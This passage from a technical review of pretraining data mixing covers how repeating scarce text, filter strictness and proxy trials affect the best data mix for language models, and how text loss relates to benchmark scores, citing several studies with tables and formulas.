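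Repetition also changes the best split between parameters and tokens. For any amount of unique text, Hoffmann's law gives a best model size for a single pass. Muennighoff and colleagues found that parameters beyond that size also lose value, and faster than repeated tokens do. The decay constant is 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for repeated tokens. A lab that has run out of text should therefore put more of its extra compute into passes than into parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10^21 operations, the model sized by their law had 27 per cent fewer parameters than the one sized by Hoffmann's law, and it reached a lower loss.

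### Scarce text mixed with fresh text

Developers usually repeat only a small, valuable source and fill the rest of the run with fresh web text. Sedova and colleagues at Apple studied this with more than 2,000 training runs of models with 101 to 805 million parameters. Their scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They cut each one to a chosen size, mixed it with plentiful English web text and measured the loss on held-out text from the same scarce source.

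With 50 million German tokens, a high German weight first lowered the loss on German and later raised it, because the model began to memorise the text instead of learning from it. The number of times the text was repeated determined when this began, so the same weight could be safe with a large German source and harmful with a small one. In a check with a pool of about 60 billion German tokens, which no run exhausted, a higher German weight always gave a lower German loss.

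The best repetition count rose as training got longer, to as many as 15 to 20 passes. Most of these runs lasted about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also trained for longer. This is what happened with 50 million German tokens:

| | 101 million parameters | 539 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the run | 10.1 billion | 53.9 billion |
| Best weight for German | 9.5% | 1.9% |
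| German tokens processed | 0.96 billion | 1.02 billion |
| Passes over the German text | 19 | 20 |

The best weight fell by a factor of five from the small model to the large one, while the repetition count hardly changed. With the small model's weight of 9.5 per cent, the large model would have gone through the German text about 100 times, and with the large model's 1.9 per cent, the small model would have made only four passes.

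The agreement between 19 and 20 may be partly a coincidence. About 20 was also the most passes over this source that Sedova and colleagues tried with the 539-million-parameter model, so its best number of passes could be higher. They also found that a larger model has a lower best number than a small one when both train on the same number of tokens. Longer training raises the best number, which in this example roughly cancels the effect of the larger model.

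### A mixing law with repetition in it

Sedova and colleagues built the repetition count into a formula for the loss on the scarce source. It uses the same expression for repeated text as Muennighoff's, with its own fitted R:

D_T = U × (1 + R × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R)))

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D_T

L = E + B/D_eff^β + γ × h

D_T is the effective amount of scarce text. The constant τ measures how much a fresh token from the scarce source is worth compared with a token of generic web text. The generic text, (1 − h) × D, counts in full because it never repeats. The last term is a cost for giving the scarce source more weight. For several model sizes at once, they add Hoffmann's size penalty and multiply the data term by a power of N:

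L = E + A/N^α + B × N^δ/D_eff^β + γ × h

With a positive δ, a shortage of effective data hurts a large model more than a small one.

The formula explains why the repetition count is more stable than the weight. Leave out the last term for a moment, so that the best mix is simply the one with the most effective data. Moving one token of the budget from generic text to the scarce source loses one generic token and gains τ × exp(−(r − 1)/R). The best mix is the one where the gain equals the loss:

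τ × exp(−(r − 1)/R) = 1

r = 1 + R × ln τ

D, N and U do not appear in this result. A lab should repeat the scarce source until one more token from it is worth no more than a fresh token from the web. With made-up values of 5 for τ and 10 for R, the best count is about 17 passes at any scale. For a source of 50 million tokens, that means a weight of 8.5 per cent in a run of 10 billion tokens and 1.7 per cent in a run of 50 billion. Adding the term γ × h makes the best count depend on scale, as it does in the experiments.

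To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first half of each training run and predicted the best weight in the second half. They calculated how many training tokens a lab would waste by using the predicted weight instead of the best one. The median waste was 26 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for a law like Shukor's, in which repeated tokens count as fresh. On German, the predicted weight was typically off by a factor of 1.2 with repetition in the formula and a factor of 4 without it.

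Predictions for a larger model were much worse. When Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the smaller models and applied it to the largest, the waste was 24 per cent for mathematics and 58 per cent for German. For French and Swahili it was at least 94 per cent with every formula they tried. They attribute this to the narrow range of weights tested at that size. The law is more reliable for predicting longer training of one model than for predicting a larger model.

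Real mixes have several scarce sources, and the law may not need a new fit for each combination. The researchers used the law from the two-language runs to choose repetition counts separately for Wikipedia (35 passes) and scientific papers (17 passes). A model trained on both at those counts had a lower average loss than the best model from a search that weighted each source in proportion to its size. The exact count mattered little, since a wide range of counts gave a loss no worse than the best mix would give with 10 per cent less compute.

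### Four passes or twenty?

Sedova and colleagues contrast their 15 to 20 passes with the familiar limit of four, and credit the difference to the fresh text in the mix. But four passes is roughly how far a lab can replace fresh text with repeated text before the loss gets worse, while 15 to 20 is the point at which a lab with no more text of that kind should stop repeating it. Muennighoff and colleagues also found worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes with a single source, so mixing in fresh text may raise the useful number of passes less than the comparison suggests.

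Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, asked both questions about the same four domains. They mixed one domain at a time with fresh web text, and gave every model the same number of tokens per parameter, which was more than 100. With a fixed amount of unique text, the loss on the domain was lowest after this many passes:

| Domain | Best number of passes |
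|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

They then kept the domain's share of the run fixed and replaced some of its unique text with repeats. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text were almost as good as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two passes. The rule of four is therefore an average that allows too much repetition for some domains. The loss on news and scientific papers from outside the mix hardly changed, so these moderate amounts of repetition mostly hurt the repeated domain.

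These best counts are far below 20, but the scarce sources were also much larger relative to the run. Unique text from the domain made up 2.5 to 10 per cent of all training tokens, whereas 50 million German tokens are only 0.5 per cent of a run of 10 billion. A source whose unique text equals a tenth of the run would fill 70 per cent of it after seven passes, leaving only 30 per cent for everything else. In Sedova's runs with Wikipedia and scientific papers, the best count was about 30 when the two sources together made up 0.4 per cent of the run's tokens, and below 7 when they made up 10 per cent. The two studies roughly agree where their conditions overlap. Within their own range, Jingwei Li and colleagues found that the amount of unique text had almost no effect on the best count.

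If the token count stays fixed as the model grows, the best number of passes over the data falls towards one, which explains why earlier studies warned against repetition in large models. The best number rises slightly with model size when tokens grow in proportion to parameters, as they do under Hoffmann's rule. A number of passes that is safe for a small proxy model should then be safe for a large one with the same number of tokens per parameter.

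The best number of repetitions was higher in domains with a lower loss, with a correlation of −0.94. In the researchers' theoretical model, each pass teaches the network more of the real patterns in the text and also more of the chance features of that sample. The chance features outweigh the patterns sooner when the text is noisy and hard to predict. The correlation comes from only four domains, so it is weak evidence for predicting the best number in another domain.

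The learning rate also affects how much repetition a model tolerates. In a separate test, the model tolerated the most when the rate stayed constant, and less the earlier the rate began to fall. Sedova's runs and the main runs by Jingwei Li and colleagues used a constant rate. Most large training runs lower the rate, so they may have to stop repeating data earlier than either study suggests.

### Why short trials pick the wrong mix

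A lab can also run its trials on the full-size model but stop them early. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed that this can go badly wrong when a source is scarce. They mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, with fresh web text. The full run had 3.74 billion tokens, and the trials were a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and half as long. At each length, they searched for the mix with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText.

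In the full run, a model with 1.17 billion parameters did best with 15 per cent WikiText, which it passed through 4.8 times. In the shortest trial, it did best with 100 per cent. That trial used only 234 million tokens, so even training on WikiText alone meant only two passes, too few to show the harm from heavier repetition. Training on WikiText alone for the full run would mean 32 passes.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the trial. If a trial has a sixteenth of the tokens, it should use a sixteenth of WikiText, so that any given weight produces the same repetition count as in the full run. Zhou and colleagues took this procedure from the developers of the MiniMax-01 model. It gave these results for the 1.17-billion-parameter model:

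| Tokens in the run | Best WikiText share, all of WikiText available | Passes | Best WikiText share, WikiText cut in proportion | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% | 4.8 |

With shares that sum to one, the shortest ordinary trial misses the best mix for WikiText by 0.85, and the matched trial misses it by 0.10. When abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, replace WikiText, the errors are 0.70 and 0.15. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a single low-compute trial can recover a nearly optimal mix. This overstates the result for WikiText. The matched trial avoids the ordinary trial's much larger error, but its weight of 5 per cent is only a third of the best weight.

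Extrapolating from ordinary trials at several lengths works about as well as using a matched trial. The best number of passes rose from 2.0 to 2.8 between the two shortest trials, a factor of 1.4 for one doubling. At that rate, three more doublings give 7.7 passes in the full run, or a WikiText share of 24 per cent. This is off from the best share by 0.09, slightly less than the matched trial's error, but the two trials together process three times as many tokens as the matched trial. With all four trial lengths, plain extrapolation is off by 0.014, while a fit to all four matched trials is off by 0.109. But running all four lengths takes almost as many tokens for each mix as the full run, so the matched trial's main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens.

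For the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters, matching the repetition count raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55. This model needed about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run. A sixteenth of WikiText is only 7 million tokens, which Zhou and colleagues think is too little text to learn from, however often it is repeated.

Every trial used the same model size as the run it was meant to predict, so these results apply to longer training, not to larger models. The biggest model was also trained on only about three tokens per parameter, far from any compute-optimal ratio. The target was always the scarce source, so a lab that also cared about the loss on web text would want less repetition in all of these mixes.

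The best mix is harder to find when two sources are scarce. When the researchers mixed WikiText, PubMed and web pages, the mix chosen from a single matched trial had too much web text. For a model with 757 million parameters, matched trials at two lengths were enough to find the best mix on their grid, but for a model with 124 million, it took trials at four lengths to come close.

### A strict filter or a loose one?

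Developers can often choose how large a good source is. They score web documents for quality and keep those above a threshold, so a stricter filter gives better text but less of it. A long training run must then repeat the smaller set more often. Because of this quality–quantity trade-off, the best threshold depends on how long the run is.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small, high-quality dataset can lose its advantage when it is repeated. The paper compared CLIP models, which learn to match images to captions, trained on either 128 million image–caption pairs or the best 10 per cent of them according to a popular filter. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was ahead by 7.5 per cent in average accuracy on 18 tasks. The model trained on all the pairs overtook it after about 450 million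 examples, by which point the filtered set had been repeated about 35 times.

Their law starts from an ordinary power law for the error, a × n^b + d, where n is the number of examples and b is negative. The exponent b measures how useful the data are, and its size halves after a fixed number of repeats. On the first pass, the exponent was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth had been on the first pass. The researchers fitted these constants to each quality band separately, then predicted the results of combining bands without training on any combination. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the best choice was the top 10 per cent of pairs for up to 100 million examples, the top 20 per cent for up to about 350 million, and the top 30 per cent beyond that.

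The pattern carries over to language models, though at different thresholds, because CLIP learns by comparing each image with many captions. Doubling its dataset therefore offers four times as many comparisons, and developers routinely train CLIP models for 30 to 40 passes. Sedova and colleagues trained language models of about 100 million parameters on mixes of filtered and unfiltered web text, and measured loss on the text used to train their quality classifier. Documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles of quality gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens. After that, the broader band from the 90th to the 99th percentile was better. By 30 billion tokens, that band's loss was 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 per cent, which held only 26 million tokens.

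When the researchers gave every band five times as much text, the broader band overtook the stricter one only at about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much, the stricter band was still ahead at 30 billion. When they cut all the bands to the same size, the strictest filter won throughout. The looser filter therefore wins only because it reduces repetition, and a lab with a larger pool of documents can keep using a stricter filter for longer training runs.

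A lab can also supplement a small source with a different kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the natural language with Python code. Replacing up to half of it did not lower the average score on 19 language tasks, but replacing more did. They suggest doubling the data by adding code and then training on the mix for four passes, to get eight times as many useful tokens.

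Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, put quality, mix, repetition and model size into one formula. They sorted English web text into six bands by quality and gave each band a value per token, which came out about 60 per cent lower with each step down. The value that a model gets from a band levels off as it repeats the band, and it does so in fewer passes for larger models. The formula adds up the bands and turns the total into a predicted loss. Using it, Fengze Liu and colleagues calculated the best mixes for a pool of 500 billion unique tokens, of which the top band holds 25 billion. The passes in this table follow from the shares:

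| Tokens in the run | 1.2 billion parameters: share of the top band | Passes | 7 billion parameters: share of the top band | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 76% | 9 | 55% | 7 |
| 500 billion | 62% | 12 | 50% | 10 |
| 800 billion | 50% | 16 | 44% | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 50% | 20 | 40% | 16 |

As in Sedova's German runs, the best share of the scarce text falls as training gets longer while the number of passes rises, and a larger model does best with fewer passes in a run of the same length. But here the best number of passes is far from constant, and for the larger model it more than doubles between 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Keeping it at 7 would put too little of the scarce text into the longer run, and keeping the share at 55 per cent would put in too much.

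These shares are predictions from a formula that is better supported in some respects than in others. Fengze Liu and colleagues fitted it to 27 runs on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted results for models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15 per cent. What they call loss is calculated from accuracy on five benchmarks, not measured on held-out text. On 25 new mixes at a single model size, the correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.76, good enough to discard poor mixes but not to separate close ones. They trained a model on a mix chosen by the formula at only one size, 2.5 billion parameters, where it did better than the fixed mixes they compared it with.

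## Does a mix with lower loss also do better on tasks?

Most mixing laws predict the loss on held-out text, but developers want models that answer questions, write programs and solve problems. The difference matters little when only model size or token count changes. A bigger model has a lower loss on nearly every kind of text, as Kaplan and colleagues found on books and Wikipedia, so almost any text can be used to measure the improvement. But a larger share of code in the mix lowers the loss on code and usually raises it on other text, so a lab that compares two mixes has to decide which losses matter.

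Benchmark scores also measure something different from loss. Benchmark questions are written differently from ordinary web pages, so a low loss on web text doesn't guarantee a low loss on the correct answers. And a model gets a multiple-choice question right only when it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one, so its loss can fall for a long time before its score changes.

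### Equal losses, different results on tasks

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured how loss on general text relates to loss on benchmark answers. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Some came from public models, and the rest came from models they trained themselves, which used the Llama design (a Transformer) or the Mamba design (not a Transformer) and had about 420 million parameters. They trained these models on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4, or a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on five text corpora and on the correct answers to nine benchmarks.

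For a given training corpus, the results fell along a curve:

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

The two E's are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus can reach on the text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve, and the tokeniser and network design usually had a small effect. Changing the training corpus moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly.

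A lab that keeps its mix fixed can therefore fit the curve on small models and use it to predict a larger model's task loss from its text loss. A lab that compares two mixes has two curves, and the mix with the lower text loss can have the higher task loss. That happened with the Llama models of 417 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training corpus | Average loss on five text corpora | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU | Average loss on five benchmarks |
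|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

The Pile model had the lowest text loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model was far better on the benchmarks. The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models had the same text loss but differed by 0.74 on the benchmarks, mostly because of MMLU. The C4 model was the best of the three on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Without MMLU, C4 moves ahead of the Pile on the benchmark average (4.65 against 4.74, where lower is better), but FineWeb-Edu still leads with 4.49.

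The average text loss also depends on which test corpora it includes. One of the five was the Pile itself, and without it the C4 model has the lowest average. The study compared whole corpora and did not vary the shares of sources within a corpus. A modest change in domain weights may move the curve much less.

### Scores are harder to predict than losses

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, studied benchmark scores instead of the loss on answers. They reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who trained models of many sizes on several corpora and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, they checked whether the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as e raised to the power of the loss. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, the score got worse as the loss fell,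 rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise or no trend.

The 39 per cent is the share of tasks on which a lab could safely extrapolate the score. A lower loss helps on more tasks than that, because a score that jumps suddenly still improves as the loss falls.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of test text can reverse a comparison between training corpora. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups had the same HellaSwag score at any given loss. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models at the same loss when it was measured on C4, but lower when it was measured on code.

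Each comparison used the same models and scores, and only the text used to measure loss changed. The results probably differed because RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little, so a C4 model has to be stronger on other text to match a RedPajama model's loss on code. Ranking mixes by their scores at equal loss can therefore give different results depending on the text used to measure loss.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the benchmarks. Ten of the tasks also appear in the *DataDecide* experiments, so Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 checkpoints from those experiments. On CommonsenseQA, the score rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in *DataDecide*, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.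 Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement may remove some of these problems.

The loss on the correct answers is smoother than the score. In Mayilvahanan's tests, Mamba never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. Several methods described below therefore predict this loss first and then the score, or use the loss alone.

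Web-text loss can still be a good guide when the tasks resemble web text. *FastMix* (2026) uses tiny proxy models to search for the mix with the lowest loss on Pile-CC. The chosen mix averaged 48.2 over 14 benchmarks, against 47.2 for RegMix and 47.5 for another method, CLIMB, and scored highest on nine of the 14. The benchmarks include HellaSwag and others that test common sense, which web pages cover well. A lab training a model for programming has less reason to trust the same loss.

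### Domains that help one task and hurt another

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated how each domain affects each benchmark. They took 52 public models, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters and known training mixes, and sorted the training sources into eight domains. Then they fitted Hoffmann's formula to 11 benchmarks, with the token term changed to

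B/D^β × 1/((h_1 D)^(γ_1 h_1) × (h_2 D)^(γ_2 h_2) × …)

A positive γ means that tokens from a domain lower the loss on the benchmark faster than average, and a negative γ means they lower it more slowly. Each benchmark has its own γ values. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, γ was 1.34 for mathematics, 0.47 for code, and negative for books and encyclopedias. Model size and token count alone explained 41 per cent of the variation in HumanEval results, and adding the data mix raised this to 92 per cent.

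Removing a domain can also change how much a model gains from more data. The token exponent on HumanEval was 0.45 with the full Dolma 1.7 corpus and 0.18 without its code. Ten times as many tokens would divide the token penalty by 2.8 with code and by only 1.5 without it. Shukor and colleagues gained little by letting the exponents vary with the mix, but every text mix in their grid included some code.

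These estimates are correlations among models that differ in many ways, and the public models cover only a few distinct mixes. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore trained new models, with 30 and 150 million parameters, on the mixes that their law predicted would be best and worst for each of three tasks. In all six comparisons, the predicted best mix gave a lower loss on the correct answers than the predicted worst mix. On HumanEval, the 150-million-parameter model had a loss of 0.72 bits per byte of the correct answer with the predicted best mix and 1.06 with the predicted worst.

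Comparisons with an equal-weight mix were less consistent. The smaller model did better with equal weights than with the mix chosen for IFEval, a test of following instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the larger model did better with the supposedly worst mix than with equal weights. The law seems to separate good mixes from bad ones but doesn't pinpoint the best one.

### Choosing data to match the tasks

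A lab can also choose its training data by how closely it resembles the tasks. The 7-billion-parameter runs of Shukor and colleagues pointed this way, since the mix tuned for a question-and-answer dataset scored highest on MMLU. The researchers behind *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applied the idea to individual documents:

1. Take questions from the training sets of the target benchmarks, and a sample of 10 million web documents.
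2. Use a language model to turn every text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. Rank the documents by similarity to each question, and score each document by its best rank for any question.
4. Train a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, run it over the whole pool of web text, and keep the best 10 per cent of the tokens.

The researchers then trained 53 models on each dataset and fitted two-stage scaling laws, which predict the loss on the answers and convert it to accuracy. With data matched to ten standard benchmarks, a model needed 1.8 times less compute than with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, to reach the same average accuracy, and 2.5 times less on a second pool of web text. Compared with unfiltered text, it needed 4.7 times less compute on both pools. Matching the data to the benchmarks' test questions instead of their training questions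 made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from leaked answers.

The saving over unfiltered text varied widely by task. It was 10.4 times on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) but only 1.8 times on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that matching works best when a task needs facts that particular documents contain.

A source's reputation was a poor guide to task scores. Selecting web pages that resembled Wikipedia gave an average score of 55.9, compared with 56.0 with no selection. Selecting pages that resembled a set of mathematics exercises gave 60.4.

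The advantage over the existing filters held at every compute budget from 10^19 to 10^22 operations, but the best filter strictness changed with compute. Small models did best on the top 3 per cent of the pool. Under the fitted laws, the best of the four filters keeps the top 10 per cent around 10^22 operations and the top 30 per cent by 10^23. The 10^23 result is a long extrapolation, since the largest run in the fits used about 6 × 10^21 operations. The best share of the pool grew roughly as C^0.25, where C is compute, so a lab with ten times the compute should keep about 1.8 times as much text.

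Repetition was the cause with strict filters in longer runs, but it can't be the cause here, because these models saw each document once. The shift was also much more gradual when the researchers trained a model of fixed size for longer. They suggest that larger models can learn from more varied and noisier text. A lab that relied on small models would have picked the right method but too strict a filter.

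### Two datasets that swap places

The same researchers also matched the data to one benchmark at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of each selection. The model trained on data matched to HellaSwag scored 61.5 per cent on HellaSwag and 28.7 per cent on MMLU. Matching the data to MMLU gave 50.8 per cent on HellaSwag and 53.0 per cent on MMLU. Matching it to all ten benchmarks together gave 59.9 per cent on HellaSwag and 48.9 per cent on MMLU.

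To say which dataset is best, a lab has to decide how much each benchmark counts. If MMLU has weight w and HellaSwag has weight 1 − w, the combined score is w × MMLU + (1 − w) × HellaSwag:

| Weight on MMLU | Data matched to HellaSwag | Data matched to MMLU | Data matched to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5 | 50.8 | 59.9 |
| 20% | 54.9 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| 50% | 45.1 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| 80% | 35.3 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
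| 100% | 28.7 | 53.0 | 48.9 |

The HellaSwag data beat the MMLU data when MMLU has less than 31 per cent of the task weight and lose to them above that, so which dataset is better depends on the task weights. These datasets are selections of documents, but the same problem arises when choosing domain weights. In the 55-billion-parameter tests by Li and colleagues, the mix from Ye's law beat the unchanged small-model mix under balanced task weights but would have lost to it under code-heavy ones.

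A lab can reject a dataset without weighting the tasks, though, if another dataset does better on every task. In a longer run of 1.4 trillion tokens, unfiltered web text did worse on all ten benchmarks than the data matched to them. When a lab does need weights, they can be approximate. In the table, the data matched to all ten benchmarks are the best choice whenever MMLU has between about 7 and 69 per cent of the weight.

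Leaving a task out of the target amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The researchers tested the cost of this with 39 other benchmarks. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the average scores were:

| Training data | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The data matched to the ten standard benchmarks gave the best results on those ten and the worst on the rest, even though the ten cover science, general knowledge and common sense. Matching to the 39 instead lowered scores by 1.5 points on the ten and raised them by 2.2 on the others. For a general-purpose model, matching data to a broad set of tasks is safer than matching it to the few that researchers usually report.

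### Predicting scores from many losses

Once a lab has chosen its weights, it still needs to predict the scores of mixes it hasn't trained on. Li and colleagues, who proposed the CAMEL law, do this by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve for each benchmark, with the losses on many validation sets as its inputs:

accuracy = F + A/(1 + exp(k_1 L_1 + k_2 L_2 + … + k_n L_n + B))

L_1 to L_n are the losses, and each k measures how much its loss matters for the benchmark. F is the floor on accuracy, such as 25 per cent for guessing among four answers. When the k's are positive, accuracy stays near F while the losses are high, then rises as they fall and levels off at F + A. B sets where the rise happens.

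Using several losses lets the curve distinguish between mixes that have the same average loss. Here is a made-up case with two validation sets, textbooks and dialogue, and two benchmarks. F is 0.25, A is 0.65 and B is −9 for both benchmarks. The exam benchmark has k = 3 for textbooks and 1 for dialogue, and the conversation benchmark has the reverse:

| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on textbooks | 2.00 | 2.20 |
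| Loss on dialogue | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| Average loss | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| Predicted accuracy on the exam | 64% | 59% |
| Predicted accuracy on conversation | 45% | 56% |

Mix 2 has the lower average loss but does worse on the exam. A curve based on the average loss alone would have ranked it first on both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues report that they needed more than 200 validation sets to predict the scores accurately. Fitting a mixing law to each loss would take too many coefficients, so they treat the weighted sum inside the exponential, without B, as a single loss for each benchmark and fit CAMEL to that. The fitted law predicts the sum for any mix and model size, and the curve converts it into an accuracy. They then search for the mix with the highest weighted average accuracy. Fitting the curve takes little extra compute, because every training run produces many checkpoints with both losses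 and scores.

They used 80 checkpoints from models of several sizes to fit the curves for 14 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code in English and Chinese. The predictions for 20 other checkpoints were close on every benchmark. But with more than 200 losses, each curve has more than 200 coefficients, so 80 checkpoints can't determine them all. The predictions can still be good because losses on different texts tend to fall together as models improve. The predictions are less reliable for a mix that changes the losses in a different pattern, for instance by lowering the loss on code while raising it on everything else.

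Seven of the 14 benchmarks guided the search for the mix. On the other seven, the 55-billion-parameter model trained on CAMEL's mix had the highest average accuracy of the models compared. But most of these seven closely resemble benchmarks used in the search, which weakens the result as evidence of general ability. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the easier and harder sets of one collection of science questions, and MBPP, like HumanEval, consists of short programming problems. Only HellaSwag and TriviaQA are clearly different from the search benchmarks. The comparison also varied the mixing law but not the step from loss to score, so it doesn't show how much the logistic curve contributed.

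In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) measure loss only on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, rather than on general text. They fit a version of Ye's exponential law to small models and search for the mix with the lowest average loss over the tasks. The Allen Institute for AI used this method in developing its Olmo 3 models.

The small models used to rank mixes can't be too small. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixes much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a correlation of about 0.89 or more, but for models with 1 million parameters the correlation was only 0.73. Mayee Chen and colleagues examined RegMix's public code and found that its "1-million-parameter" models had closer to 15 million, so RegMix doesn't show that 1 million is enough.

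They also compared fitting one law to the average loss with fitting a separate law to each task and averaging the predictions. The separate laws predicted the results for new mixes better, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.87. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mix chosen with the separate laws had an average loss of 0.765 bits per byte on the answers, compared with 0.774 for the mix chosen with the single law.
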